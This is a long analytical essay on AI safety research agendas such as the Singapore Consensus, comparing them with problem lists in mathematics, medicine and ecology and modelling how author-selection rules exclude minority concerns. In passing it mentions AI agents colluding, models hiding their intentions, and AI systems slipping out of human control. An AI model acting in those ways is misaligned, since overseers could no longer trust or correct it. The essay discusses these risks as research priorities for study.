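*Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, goes further and presents the list's three categories (risk assessment, development and control) as a roadmap for governments. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which supplied two of the five writing coordinators, wrote the post. They also write that an OECD project to compare AI systems with human abilities "directly supports" the goal of risk assessment, but they don't claim that the OECD started or changed the project because of the list. A government could link its whole research programme to the list in this way without changing what it funds.

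Singapore's own decision to hold a second meeting is the clearest one to follow from the list. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* explains that experts met again in May 2026 to update the priorities because companies were deploying more AI agents and misuse was growing. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. They made societal resilience a fourth category, covering preparation for failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. They also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which is closer to practical guidance than to a research list.

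The existence of a 2026 edition shows that the host considered the exercise worth repeating, but it is little evidence about other governments. The summary and introduction of that edition describe what has changed in AI since 2025 but don't mention any law, budget or research programme that resulted from the first edition. The 2026 edition still expresses the hope that it will inform research funding, and it reports that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

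A similarity between the list and a government's later plans would not show that the list influenced those plans, because the list also drew on government work. The UK institute's funding priorities were among the drafters' sources, and three of its staff contributed to the first edition. If the institute now funds a topic from the list, it may be continuing with its own earlier plan. The same problem applies to the surveys. For example, Reuel and colleagues discuss watermarking (marking AI-generated content with a signal that software can detect but people can't) partly because policymakers had already taken up the idea.

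A distinctive topic would make a better test. The 2025 text has a separate section on metrology, the science of measurement, which is unusual in a list of AI safety problems. If a country had opened an AI metrology programme in late 2025 and cited the list as a reason in its budget papers, that would be fairly good evidence of influence. But a national measurement laboratory might have wanted such a programme anyway, and one of the list's contributors came from France's. A full answer would require comparing strategies, institutes' research agendas and budgets from before and after May 2025, and asking the officials responsible why they made each change.

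The 2026 edition no longer has a separate section on metrology. The organisers call the list a living document, and a field that changes this fast needs regular updates. But the two editions are only 14 months apart, and public research programmes usually run for longer. If an institute had organised its work around the first edition's headings, its programme would already no longer match the list.

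### How qualifications get lost

Qualifications are easy to cut when someone condenses a list. Watermarking is a good case to follow because it appears in the governance survey, in both editions of the Singapore text, and in a note at the front of the second edition that sorts the research priorities by policy area.

| Document | Assessment of watermarking |
|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | It is unclear whether current methods can do what policymakers want, or whether they will withstand better AI |
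| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | It is imperfect, because people can undo it by tampering; it needs more reliable methods and wider integration |
| 2026 edition, main text | It is still imperfect, but the largest barrier is getting companies to standardise and integrate it |
| 2026 edition, policy note | The main barrier is standardisation and adoption |

The drafters may be right that adoption is now the main obstacle. In the main text they compare watermarks with fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. But a legislator who read only the policy note would not learn that people can remove a watermark, and might expect a law requiring watermarks to achieve more than it can. The note does give the number of the section that explains this weakness.

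Drafters who condense a survey can also take a side in a dispute without saying so. The interpretability survey left open how to judge the field's methods. The Singapore drafters cite it in their only paragraph on interpretability, where they describe the current frontier as techniques that find and fix flaws better than methods without access to a model's internals. An official reading that paragraph would not know that some of the field disputes this view.

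Information about how far the experts agreed is also lost. The first edition aimed to identify points of broad consensus, but the IMDA officials describe the result as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". IMDA later called it a shared global understanding of the research problems that matter most. None of the contributors had to endorse a ranking, and the 2026 edition acknowledges in its conclusion, on page 51, that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research. Its executive summary, which officials are much more likely to read, mentions only a high level of agreement.

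A short phrase can mislead even if nobody shortens it. The forum post by Krueger and Anwar uses the phrase "safety/performance trade-offs", and one commenter worried about how governance readers would take it. The commenter compared it with "alignment tax", an older name for the performance that developers give up to make a system behave as intended. Both phrases make it sound as if developers can always get safety by giving up some performance, and the newer one may also suggest that they will never have to accept a hard limit on what a system can do. The commenter grants that the newer phrase doesn't logically imply any of this, and doesn't expect it to harm work on the safety of near-term language models.

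Krueger and Anwar meant something much less reassuring, because they expect the trade-offs to persist, to make coordination between developers harder, and to make technical research insufficient on its own. They think nobody can yet provide high assurance that the most advanced systems are safe, so an official can't simply decide how much of those systems' performance to give up. The commenter's suggested replacement for "safety", "lower bound on risk", is more accurate, though the commenter admitted it isn't pithy.

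The comment is a prediction about readers, and it comes with no example of an official who misread the phrase. The Singapore documents can't be used to test it, because neither edition has a section on these trade-offs. The documents emphasise research that rivals can share with little or no loss of competitive advantage. Such research exists, and it is a sensible place for rivals to start. But officials who rely on these documents will get the impression that cooperation is easier than Krueger and Anwar think it is, even though the second edition also warns that developers in a race may cut corners on managing risk.

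### The case for one shared text

Without a shared text, officials would have to compare the sources and reconcile their definitions themselves. The language-model survey is one of 14 sources, and its main text alone is more than three times as long as the first Singapore edition. The drafters also found that different authors had "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes", so they added a glossary, without claiming that their definitions were better than others.

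Governments with few specialists probably benefit most. The IMDA officials argue in their post that a common vocabulary would help Southeast Asian countries coordinate research and regulation. They were promoting their own agency's project, but the argument is plausible, because a country without a safety institute can't easily check 14 documents against one another. Contributors also came from both American and Chinese institutions, so a government can cite the list without appearing to adopt a rival's agenda.

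Officials also need the material arranged around the decisions they face. The policy note in the 2026 edition does this by grouping research under seven concerns, including cyberattacks, child safety and mental health. On child safety, the note describes the science as comparatively mature and says the main constraints are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can't easily remove. Its conclusion adds that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents. These admissions are credible because they weaken the case for giving researchers more money. They could also be more useful to a government than another research topic, since they suggest that it should do more to get developers to use existing safeguards.

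The main danger of a single text is that its mistakes spread to everyone who relies on it. Two rival agendas at least show an official where experts disagree. A shared text can do the same if its drafters include the disagreement, as they did in the first Singapore edition's section on loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The edition quotes the International AI Safety Report on how likely this is within the next several years. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

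The corresponding section of the 2026 edition omits that passage. The drafters do caution that assessing the risk is still more prediction than empirical science, but an official could take this to mean that experts share the same uncertainty, when a year earlier they held sharply different views. The disagreement may have narrowed since then, although the drafters don't say so. The original passage was only a few sentences long, so they probably didn't cut it for lack of space.

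## Evidence from problem lists in other fields

The large AI safety surveys are at most about three years old, so there is little record of what came of them. Mathematicians, doctors and ecologists have kept problem lists for longer, and in a few cases someone has measured the results. These lists also differ in who could propose problems and whether anyone ranked them.

### Mathematics

David Hilbert presented ten problems at a congress in Paris in 1900 and published 23. He took advice from friends but made the choice himself, and he didn't rank the problems. Mathematicians have tracked each problem ever since, but they give different totals for the number solved, partly because some are too open-ended to finish. The 23rd, for example, was to develop the calculus of variations further, which no single result could complete. The tenth was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given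 polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich settled it in 1970 by completing a proof that no such procedure exists.

The Kirby lists cover one field, low-dimensional topology, the study of knots, surfaces, and spaces of three and four dimensions. Rob Kirby gathered about 80 problems by telephone, by letter and at conferences, and published them in 1978. A second list of 415 problems followed in 1997. Many people suggested problems, but Kirby said in Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024) that he was "pretty much the final arbiter" of the first list.

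In 2023 Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman ran a workshop to produce a third list, K3. Their summary of the workshop, *K3*, credits the earlier lists with unifying diverse ideas and guiding research. It also says that topologists regard solving a Kirby problem as a signature achievement and usually mention it in their papers. The organisers had reason to praise the earlier lists because they were promoting a successor, but other topologists describe similar effects. John Baldwin of Boston College told Quanta Magazine that if a candidate has solved a Kirby problem, a letter of recommendation will mention it. Arunima Ray's doctoral adviser gave her the second list soon after she passed her qualifying exams in 2011.

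As a graduate student in 1963, Kirby heard John Milnor present seven open problems in topology, and in 1969 he proved most cases of one of them. His university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary. He thinks the list helped because it offered more choice than the people around him did. The economic models of credit describe this mechanism, but Kirby succeeded, and students who spent years on Milnor's other problems without making progress are harder to find.

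Famous lists are a biased sample of problem lists. Every workshop at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), which hosted the K3 meeting, produces a list of eight to 48 open problems in about three hours, according to AIM's *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026). Few people outside the relevant specialties will have heard of most of these lists. Baykur and colleagues also mention later lists in parts of topology, none of which was comprehensive enough to be as influential as Kirby's.

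Even the Kirby lists have no easily cited published count of solved problems. Quanta Magazine reports that most of the earlier problems remain unsolved and that many went out of fashion. At the workshop, participants reviewed the 1997 list to choose a small percentage of its open problems for the new one. A count of solutions would therefore understate what the lists did for students like Ray and would not show which problems topologists stopped caring about.

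K3 was a much more collective effort. Three organisers, 23 invited mathematicians, five people chosen from applicants and a few locals met for a week. They discussed each proposed problem in groups until they agreed whether to include it and how to word it. Another participant then had to second the written version before it went to the editors. Colleagues who weren't there could also send proposals. The group finished about 230 problems that week, and the book, which the publisher scheduled for June 2026, has close to 400. None of the three lists ranks its problems.

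Papers have already begun to use the book. *Relative knot concordance* (2026) includes it in the references. In the abstract of *Undecidability problems for semifree DG algebras*, Manolescu and Rozenblyum announce that they have resolved half of Problem 5.16. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether two algebraic objects of a certain type are equivalent, in any of three senses. They also report that Google's AI system Gemini Deep Think / Aletheia found both of their solutions essentially autonomously. Anyone measuring the list's uptake can count a paper like this without interviewing its authors, although Manolescu spoke at the workshop and probably did not need the book to find the problem.

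### Top tens in medicine

The James Lind Alliance is a British initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians decide together which questions about a health condition most need research. Iain Chalmers and others founded it about 20 years ago, after finding that researchers often studied different questions from those that patients thought important. Each exercise, called a priority setting partnership, covers one condition or area of care and usually goes through five steps:

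1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians sets the scope, with an adviser from the Alliance as a neutral chair.
2. The group invites other patients, carers and clinicians to submit questions, usually through an open survey.
3. An information specialist removes submissions outside the scope, merges similar ones, and checks the rest against existing research. Questions that reliable evidence already answers drop out.
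4. A second survey asks people to choose the most important of the remaining questions, which produces a shortlist.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians discuss the shortlist at a workshop, rank it in small mixed groups, and agree on a top ten.

Researchers who don't also treat patients normally have no vote, so most of the people who rank the questions will not apply for the money. More than 150 partnerships have published priorities, according to Crocker, Moore and colleagues, who looked for recurring themes across them.

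Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, followed 525 top-ten priorities. About 17%, an average of fewer than two per top ten, had led to funded research that was under way or complete. Including looser outcomes, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, raised the share to 45%. The dissertation recorded no progress on the other 55%.

Higher-ranked priorities were more likely to get funding. Funders may have followed the ranking or simply agreed with the participants about what mattered. Priorities were also more likely to get funding if they named a patient group, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. This fits the prediction that clearly specified questions attract more follow-up than vague ones on the same list. But these are the four elements of a clinical trial, and medical funders already know how to pay for trials, so clarity alone may not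 explain the result.

Tatum compared the priorities only with one another. A better test of the list's effect would compare questions that only just made the top ten with those that finished eleventh or twelfth.

In *The academic impact of paediatric research agendas*, Postma and three co-authors (2024) looked for published studies instead of grants. They found 31 lists of research priorities for children's health that young people had helped to write, 22 of which were made using the James Lind Alliance method. Two researchers independently read the papers that cited each list. They counted a paper as a new study only if its authors said it addressed one of the listed priorities.

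About one in four of the 517 citations to the 31 lists came from a new study that claimed to take up a priority (131 studies). That rate is higher than the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues suggests for ordinary papers, where fewer than 17.6% of citations recorded the origin of a project. The two measures aren't equivalent, because Postma had to accept each study's published account of why it was done.

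Eight lists produced no new studies, while one on digital technology in mental health care produced 23. In 60 of the 131 studies, the first, second or last author of the list was also an author of the study. One group took part in 16 of the 18 studies based on its own list, but 22 of the 23 studies based on the mental health list came from other people. If a list is meant to recruit other people, only the remaining 71 studies count, which is about 14% of the citations and just over two per list.

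Postma points out that it isn't always a bad sign when a list's own authors do the follow-up research. In a small specialty, all the main researchers may have helped write the list, leaving nobody else who could do the work. On a subject as broad as diabetes, outsiders should be doing most of the research. Postma could not tell from the published papers whether a list represented a whole field or one team.

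Follow-up research can also defeat a list's purpose. According to Postma, Geldof and colleagues found that pharmaceutical companies drove 71% of the studies based on the priorities for inflammatory bowel disease, and that these studies concerned new medical treatments. The patients' list included other subjects, but companies funded the part that suited them. A participant in another partnership, on juvenile arthritis, said the exercise would be a waste of time and money if it ended when the top ten came out.

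Interviews show similarly uneven results. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people about what they knew of 25 partnerships. The University of Oxford's summary of that work, *How effective are efforts to involve patients and the public in changing the research agenda*, reports that the lists vary considerably in their influence on what researchers do. Many researchers Postma's team interviewed for an earlier study were hardly aware of new work based on their own lists.

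The best partnerships have a funder ready to pay for work on their priorities. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) runs the James Lind Alliance and also funds research. *Research Priorities*, a guide for social care researchers, reports that one NIHR programme funded two studies as a result of the dementia partnership. *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*, from Health and Care Research Wales, advertises a standing call for work on partnership priorities. No AI safety survey has such a call attached, and the studies of targeted grants suggest that a funding call matters more than the wording of the questions.

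### A hundred questions in ecology

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at the University of Cambridge, has organised many exercises that reduce a large pool of questions to 100. In the first, which Sutherland and colleagues published in 2006, UK government bodies, charities and universities consulted more than 600 people and submitted 1,003 ecological questions. Their representatives then met for two days to choose the 100 most relevant to policy. The organisations involved in policy made the final choice, and the scientists advised. The published list groups the questions by theme but does not rank them.

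The policy organisations strongly preferred general questions to narrow ones. Sutherland and colleagues thought this natural because policy deals with broad issues, but noted that scientists are usually better at answering specific questions. Someone therefore has to turn the broad question into a researchable one before work can begin.

Jucker and colleagues revisited a later list, about conserving biodiversity worldwide, in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018). They asked conservationists how relevant each question still was, and estimated how much research it had received by counting review articles. Several questions that respondents considered highly relevant had few reviews. Many of these concerned freshwater ecosystems, the role of social structures, or the effects of conservation measures.

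The check was a good way to find neglected questions, and it would be easy to repeat for AI safety. It can't show whether the list had any influence, because it didn't compare the 100 questions with similar ones that were left out.

### Questions from the public

*Crowdsourcing research questions in science* (Beck, Brasseur and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether outsiders' research questions are any good. It used two open calls by the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian organisation that funds and conducts medical research. The call on mental illness gave 746 usable questions from 155 people, about half of whom were practitioners such as nurses and therapists. The call on accidental injuries gave 147 questions from 147 people, most of them patients or relatives. Many took part through a website that paid them a small fee.

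For comparison, Beck and colleagues took 99 questions on mental illness and 83 on injuries from papers at scientific conferences. Experts who didn't know the source of each question rated its novelty, scientific impact and practical impact from 1 to 5. One senior scientist rated the mental illness questions, and four experts rated the injury questions.

Beck and colleagues used one question from each contributor so that a few prolific people would not dominate the mental illness results. In one comparison they picked each person's question at random, and in another they picked the highest-rated one. Their estimates imply the following shares of questions rated 4 or 5.

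| Mental illness questions | Novelty | Scientific impact | Practical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' questions | 23% | 32% | 29% |
| Public, one at random from each person | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| Public, best from each person | 47% | 55% | 65% |

The differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. However, the random questions had clearly lower average ratings than the scientists' questions for novelty and scientific impact, and about the same for practical impact. The public's questions on injuries had lower average ratings on all three measures, but the best fifth matched the scientists' questions on average for novelty and scientific impact and scored higher for practical impact.

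The last row of the table is biased in the public's favour. The same expert's ratings were used both to choose each person's best question and to score it, so any lucky high rating raises that person's score. The scientists' questions were not selected this way. When Beck and colleagues allowed for how many questions each person had submitted, the public's advantage disappeared. They defend the comparison by arguing that conference papers have also been selected, by their authors and by reviewers. The safest conclusion is that members of the public can supply some good questions, especially practical ones, if someone sorts through the rest.

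Sorting is itself unreliable. After the four experts on injuries spent a day discussing their disagreements, their agreement was still only 0.44 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If experts in an established branch of medicine disagree this much about which questions are good, a convener's choice of AI safety problems must also depend a good deal on who takes part.

About 59% of the public's questions in both projects only restated a problem, without suggesting a cause or a solution. The language-model survey's question 61, on how to train agents not to collude, would fall into this category, although experts wrote it. Beck and colleagues took their scientists' questions from finished papers, so the scientists had already found a way to study them. Questions on an agenda are at an earlier stage, so a fairer test would compare the public's questions with those that scientists put on lists.

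### What AI safety can borrow

| List | Who could propose problems | Ranked | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | Hilbert | No | Problem by problem, with no agreed total |
| Kirby, 1978 and 1997 | Topologists whom Kirby consulted | No | Informally, through solvers' papers |
| K3, 2026 | Workshop participants and colleagues | No | Too early |
| James Lind Alliance | Patients, carers and clinicians | Yes | Grants and new studies |
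| 100 questions | Policy organisations and scientists | No | Research effort on each question, for one list |
| Ludwig Boltzmann projects | Anyone who answered the call | No | Expert ratings of the questions |
| Large AI safety surveys | Conveners, co-authors and other experts | No | No |

The prestige of solving a Kirby problem depends on everyone being able to tell that it has been solved. Topologists could even agree on what counted as solving half of Problem 5.16. A few questions in AI safety come close to being this checkable, such as the request for a collusion benchmark, but nobody could truthfully be credited with solving most of the others. Conveners who want their problems to carry similar prestige would have to identify the questions that have a checkable answer and accept that many important ones don't. The advantage of checkable questions may also grow, because people can give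 them to AI systems, as Manolescu and Rozenblyum did.

Hilbert's list had one author and Kirby's first two had one editor, so a list can shape a field without forty authors. It may need someone whose judgement everybody accepts, though, and a young field may not have such a person. K3 became collective partly because the subject had grown too large for Kirby to cover by telephone.

Unlike most AI safety surveys, the medical exercises include the people the research is supposed to help. For harms that are already happening, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice to distressed users, the people affected could do what patients do for the James Lind Alliance. Beck's results suggest that they would be most useful for judging practical importance. No comparable group exists yet for the question of whether future models will hide their intentions. Members of the public have a stake in the answer,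 but their experience gives them no special knowledge of the problem, and experts have little experience of it either.

Ranking would be hard to apply to the language-model survey. A partnership compares questions about one condition, and its participants can picture what an answer would mean for a patient, whereas the survey would have to rank data poisoning against job losses. The survey could still rank questions within each of its 18 challenges, which would give a funder more guidance than the present numbering.

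An easier improvement is to make follow-up work visible. Only 34% of the new studies in Postma's sample stated which priority they addressed, so Postma recommends that each list specify how to cite its items and that somebody keep a public record of who is working on each one. If the language-model survey's website showed who had taken up each question, students could see when a supposedly neglected topic had become crowded. The researchers in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations lacked this information.

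Two people could also repeat Postma's count now for the 2023 and 2024 surveys by reading the citing papers. These surveys are older than some of the paediatric lists were when Postma assessed them. If a survey with 1,000 citations followed the paediatric pattern, about 250 of the citing papers would claim to take up one of its questions, and about 140 of those would be by people other than the survey's leading authors. The real figures could be much lower, because a survey of a whole field probably attracts more background citations than a top-ten list.

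## What consensus documents leave out

Every convener needs a rule, stated or not, for which problems to include. In the introduction to the language-model survey, Anwar and colleagues say they gave priority to challenges that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)", ready for research, and highly relevant to harms from current and forthcoming language models. Near the end, they describe the same choice as a focus on challenges that are imminent and "relatively undisputed".

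"Speculative" and "disputed" don't mean quite the same thing. A concern is speculative if there is little direct evidence that the problem exists or of how large it is. It is disputed if experts disagree about it, which they often do even when there is plenty of evidence. The survey includes the effect of language models on employment, for example, although economists disagree about how large it will be.

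Anwar and colleagues refer readers to two other works for speculative challenges. David Krueger, the survey's last author, wrote one of them with Andrew Critch in 2020, so he almost certainly thought such problems mattered. The survey also leaves out agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals), AI systems that can be proven safe, and cooperative AI. Anwar and colleagues attribute these omissions to the survey's limited scope.

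A convener has good reasons for keeping speculative problems out. A first-year doctoral student needs a question that experiments can answer within a few years, and researchers may not yet know how to study a speculative problem experimentally. Dozens of people also have to put their names to the text, and if one entry strikes them or a journal's reviewers as science fiction, they may think less of the rest. Anwar and colleagues don't give these reasons, but the reasons would make sense for a survey meant to attract academics with no particular interest in safety.

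The rule works against the neglected topics that Krueger and Anwar wanted to promote. Most evidence for a problem comes from people who study it, so one that few people study will look speculative for longer. Students who choose from the list will then tend to join topics that already have researchers. Readers who don't reach the page on limitations may also assume that the authors considered a missing problem and rejected it.

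The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) follows nearly the opposite rule. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. In his foreword, Bengio says that careful analysis of emerging risks is especially valuable partly because they are so uncertain. The drafters expect other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, to deal with the broader harms. An official who read only this edition would learn a lot about loss of control but little about biased hiring software, for which the evidence is much stronger.

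### Thirty authors and one minority concern

Suppose a convener draws 30 authors independently from a field in which 10% of researchers think a certain problem is important. On average, three of the authors will share this view. If any author may add a problem, this one is left out only if none of the 30 thinks it is important. The probability of that is 0.9^30, or about 0.04, so the problem is included with probability 0.96. If half of the authors must back it, at least 15 of the 30 have to think it is important, and the probability falls to about 4 in 100 million.

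The table adds two rules in between and compares the minority concern with a problem that 60% of the field thinks important.

| Backers needed among 30 authors | Chance of entry if 10% of the field thinks the problem important | Chance of entry if 60% does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | Over 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.82 | Over 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.07 | Over 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.00000004 | 0.90 |

A convener could therefore require a second backer for each problem, which would stop one person from filling the list with problems only they care about, and still include most minority concerns. Requiring six backers would exclude nearly all of those concerns. The more popular problem gets in easily under every rule except the last, so its supporters may not notice how much the choice of rule matters to other people.

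When every author can veto a problem, the number of objectors matters more than the number of supporters. If a paper has 30 authors drawn at random from the field, and 20% of the field would object to a problem, the chance that none of the authors objects is 0.8^30, or about 0.001. Even if only 5% of the field would object, the chance is 0.21.

Adding authors makes these differences larger. With six authors, roughly the size of the early lists, the minority concern would have a 0.47 probability of inclusion if any author could add it and 0.016 if half had to back it. If any author could veto it and a fifth of the field wanted to, it would survive with probability 0.26. Increasing the number of authors from six to 30 helps a minority concern if the convener accepts anyone's suggestion, but leaves it almost no chance if the convener requires broad support or allows vetoes.

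None of the large AI safety surveys reports a formal vote on its entries. The standard for including an entry probably varies within a paper, because specialists draft their own sections and the lead authors then cut and merge them. Authors may also accept more entries when the paper's endorsement statement commits them to little.

The calculation assumes that the convener draws each author independently, but conveners mostly recruit people they know, who are likely to have similar views. Suppose the field consists of five equally large communities, and everyone with the minority concern belongs to one of them, where half the members share it. That is still 10% of the field. If the convener recruits all 30 authors from one community, and each community is equally likely to be chosen, the concern has only a 0.20 chance of entering the paper even if any author may add it. If half the authors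 must back it, the chance is 0.11, far higher than with independent draws. The rule now makes much less difference, because whether the concern enters depends mainly on who the convener is.

Real recruitment lies somewhere between these two cases. Of the 23 organisations behind the language-model survey, 22 are in North America or Europe and the other is Peking University. Anwar and colleagues admit that the governance section leans towards the United States, Europe and China, though they say they tried to avoid this bias. A group with no members from Africa, India or Latin America may not have known what it was leaving out.

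A skewed group can't easily detect its skew by asking its own members. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out that people usually identify a scientific consensus by a committee's agreement, without measuring what the whole field thinks. The committee's agreement is evidence about the field only if its members are a representative sample. If the members then judge new evidence by how well it fits the existing consensus, an orthodoxy can sustain itself.

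### What groups do with information that few members have

Even the most permissive rule for including problems in a survey requires someone to raise them. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups often miss what only some of their members know. They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom clearly had more good qualities than the others. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the group had the same information between them but each member had read only some of the best candidate's good points, only about 18% did.

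Probability explains part of this. In a later paper, Stasser and Titus modelled discussion as a process in which each person who knows a fact has some chance of mentioning it. If that chance is 0.3, a fact known to all four members comes up with probability 0.76, while a fact known to one comes up with probability 0.3. The same reasoning lowers the figures for the survey. If each author with the minority concern has only a 0.3 chance of proposing it, the probability that it enters the most permissive list falls from 0.96 to 0.60.

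Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups whose members had to pool their information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all of it from the start.

Most of these experiments used short discussions between people with no reputation at stake, whereas survey authors exchange written drafts for months and know who the specialists are. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, groups discussed more of the unshared information when everyone had heard which member knew most about which candidate. A survey that assigns its section on data poisoning to a specialist should therefore cover that topic fairly well. A concern that fits none of the planned sections is more likely to be left out, because nobody has the job of raising it.

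A minority concern is also easier to dispute than the facts in these experiments. Once somebody mentioned a candidate's good quality, the rest of the group had little reason to doubt it, whereas an author who raises a speculative problem may have to persuade 29 colleagues who already know the arguments and find them weak. The experiments explain how a group can overlook a concern, but not what happens after the group discusses it.

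### Ice sheets and cautious projections

Climate science has a well-documented case of a large group of experts leaving a known concern out of their main figures. In its 2007 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because models could not yet represent it well. The previous assessment, in 2001, had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres for 2100. A reader comparing the two ranges might have concluded that the danger had fallen.

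In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors argued that the pursuit of agreement had led the IPCC to play down the possibility of a larger rise in sea level, which policymakers needed to know about, especially those planning coastal defences. They wanted assessors to give evidence such as records of the distant past comparable weight to computer models, and to report the range of expert opinion where models fell short. The IPCC did say in its assessment that larger rises were possible, and estimated that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres under one simple assumption, but it gave this qualification much less prominence than its projected range.

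O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed the people involved for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They concluded that there was no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet partly because new findings had made the authors less certain about it, and partly because of how the authors were chosen and worked together. If so, a different group might have published a projection from the same evidence.

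In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of past projections with what later happened, and found that climate scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. The paper attributes this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. Alarming errors can still occur, as when the IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

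Papers with more authors may make more conservative claims, according to Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration*, describes how to organise a large project to film black holes. They suggest that as few people as possible do the writing, while everyone helps to outline the paper and comment on drafts.

The climate evidence applies only partly to AI safety. Later measurements could contradict climate scientists' numerical projections, but a list of open problems has no comparable figure to check. The direction of the bias may also differ. Many people entered AI safety because they were worried about extreme outcomes, so in some groups the least welcome opinion may be that a danger is exaggerated. A convener who recruits from such a group could omit the sceptics' questions while including all the alarming ones.

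### Beatty's and Solomon's objections

The philosopher John Beatty thinks that joint expert statements can mislead even when every sentence in them is reasonable. His main example in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) is a National Academy of Sciences panel of geneticists that advised the American public on radiation in 1956. The members' estimates of the genetic damage from radiation differed widely, but they settled on one recommended limit and did not publish the estimates, partly because they feared they would lose credibility if their disagreement was visible.

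Beatty objects that such a statement can mislead outsiders who can't assess the science themselves, because they treat the experts' agreement as evidence that the conclusion is right. The geneticists had agreed on what to say in public, which doesn't mean that each of them had reached the same conclusion. An outsider who assumed they had would have been too confident in the limit.

Beatty and Alfred Moore propose an alternative in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that a conclusion deserves authority because of the quality of the discussion behind it, and that discussion is better when the others must take a persistent minority seriously. Members of the minority can let a position stand as the group's, provided the group openly reports how many disagreed. On this view, academics who can't "speak with one voice" about AI risks, as Anwar and colleagues want them to, could still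 give policymakers clear guidance and tell them where the experts disagree.

Miriam Solomon doubts that a scientific community should aim for consensus at all. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she argues that rival theories often each explain something the other can't, so a community that settles on one too early loses part of what it knew. Her position resembles Kitcher's case for dividing researchers between methods, but she also distrusts group discussion because it can suppress what dissenters know.

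In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), Solomon examined the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held from 1977 to 2013. She found that they often took place after researchers had largely made up their minds, so they did more to publicise conclusions than to reach them. A survey that includes only undisputed problems has a similar weakness, because the people best placed to work on those problems have usually heard of them already.

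Galison and colleagues, who include philosophers and historians working inside the telescope project, took such arguments into account when they designed its organisation. They advise against enforcing consensus from the top, which they say the large particle physics collaborations do. Their proposed publication committee would coordinate reviews and make sure people get credit, but would not approve the collaboration's official opinions.

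Defenders of joint statements can reply that visible disagreement helps people who want to delay action. Tobacco companies exploited scientific doubt for decades, and the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that some dissent about climate change harms science itself, for example by leading scientists to soften their claims to avoid attack. These harms are a serious reason not to publicise every objection. But hiding a real disagreement carries a similar risk, because opponents who discover the concealment can use it to discredit the whole document.

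Another reply is that Beatty's objection is weaker against most problem surveys than against documents that claim to state what experts broadly agree on, such as the *Singapore Consensus*. Agreeing that a question is open commits an author to much less than agreeing on its answer. Two researchers who disagree about whether AI agents will collude can both sign a list that includes testing for collusion, without hiding their opinions. The objection still applies to the choice of questions in a survey, because readers see only the final list.

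A survey can make its topics more prestigious, which makes it harder for a student with an unlisted problem to persuade a supervisor that it matters. This can happen even though, as Solomon's critics could add, a list doesn't forbid anyone from working on other problems.

### When minority concerns do get in

The surveys' length is a good reason to think they omit less than these arguments suggest. The language-model survey has 214 questions, some on topics that few machine learning researchers were studying in 2024. Question 183 is whether governing bodies should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, and through which mechanisms. Question 187 is how to give more influence over governance to the marginalised groups that language models affect most.

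A question can be on the list and still get little attention. Anwar and colleagues list more than 200 questions without ranking them, so number 183 has the same standing as number 184, which is about slow government bureaucracy. A permissive inclusion rule keeps minority concerns in the survey, but without a ranking, readers can't tell whether a few authors considered one of them the most important question.

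By September 2026, 22 authors had written a paper on the pace of AI progress, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It considers the possibility that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, and years of progress might take months or less. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They ask governments to develop ways to pace the automation of AI research and to require companies to report on it.

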